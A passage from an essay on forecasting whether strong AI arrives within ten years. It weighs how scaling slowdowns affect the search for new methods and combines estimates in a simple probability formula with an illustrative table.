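Alternatives now have money and talented people behind them, including at the companies that LeCun, Sutskever and Hooker have founded. Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who test small models and publish their results. If he is right, it matters much less which methods the largest companies neglect.

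Byrnes also guesses that scaling and the search for better algorithms compete for the same resources, so limits on large training runs would speed up the search. He was writing about a deliberate pause, but a slowdown caused by diminishing returns could have a similar effect. Worse returns to scaling give companies more reason to look for other methods, so evidence for step 1 of the argument for distant strong AI is also some evidence against step 3.

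Disappointing returns could also slow the search for a different method, because frightened investors might cut funding for alternatives as well as for language models. The search would probably speed up if companies hit a technical limit while they still had plenty of money, and slow down if they stopped scaling because they had run out.

### Combining the estimates

The chance of strong AI within ten years is the sum of two possibilities:

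P = L × S + (1 − L) × M

L is the chance that language models, with ordinary improvements, are enough for strong AI. S is the chance that strong AI arrives within ten years if language models are enough, and M is the chance that it does if they are not. M has to account for everything a new method involves, including discovering it, developing it and finding any further methods it turns out to need.

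The table sets S at 80 per cent and varies the other two. The values are illustrative, but those for M roughly cover the range of the clocks' estimates. Ten per cent is a little below the estimate from 70 years of failure, and 50 per cent is close to the nine-year clock's estimate for a successor to the transformer, on the generous assumption that such a successor would be enough on its own.

| Chance that language models are enough (L) | M = 10% | M = 30% | M = 50% |
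|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 70% | 74% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| 10% | 17% | 35% | 53% |

Raising M from 10 to 50 per cent moves the answer by only 8 points for someone who is fairly sure that language models will be enough, but by 36 points for someone who is fairly sure that they won't be. Sceptics are therefore the people who most need a good estimate of how soon a new method could arrive, but they have usually put more work into showing that language models will fall short.

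If S were 50 per cent instead of 80, because compute growth slowed sharply, the answer in the middle row would drop by 15 points. The inputs are not independent, because language models that fell just short of strong AI would probably be very useful in the search for a different method. A reader who expects language models to come that close has reason to choose a higher M.

The formula also shows what someone has to believe to call strong AI far off. Suppose "far off" means a chance of less than 10 per cent within ten years, and the person gives language models a 10 per cent chance of being enough. Language models alone then contribute 8 points, so M has to be below about 2 per cent. Alexander's clocks give a much higher M, even after a large discount for wrong turns. Davidson's method, counted in calendar years from 2026, gives 2.6 per cent with his preferred starting value of 1 in 300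 and 0.9 per cent with 1 in 1,000. To get an M below 2 per cent, someone therefore has to use one of Davidson's more pessimistic starting values and ignore everything AI has learned to do since 1956.
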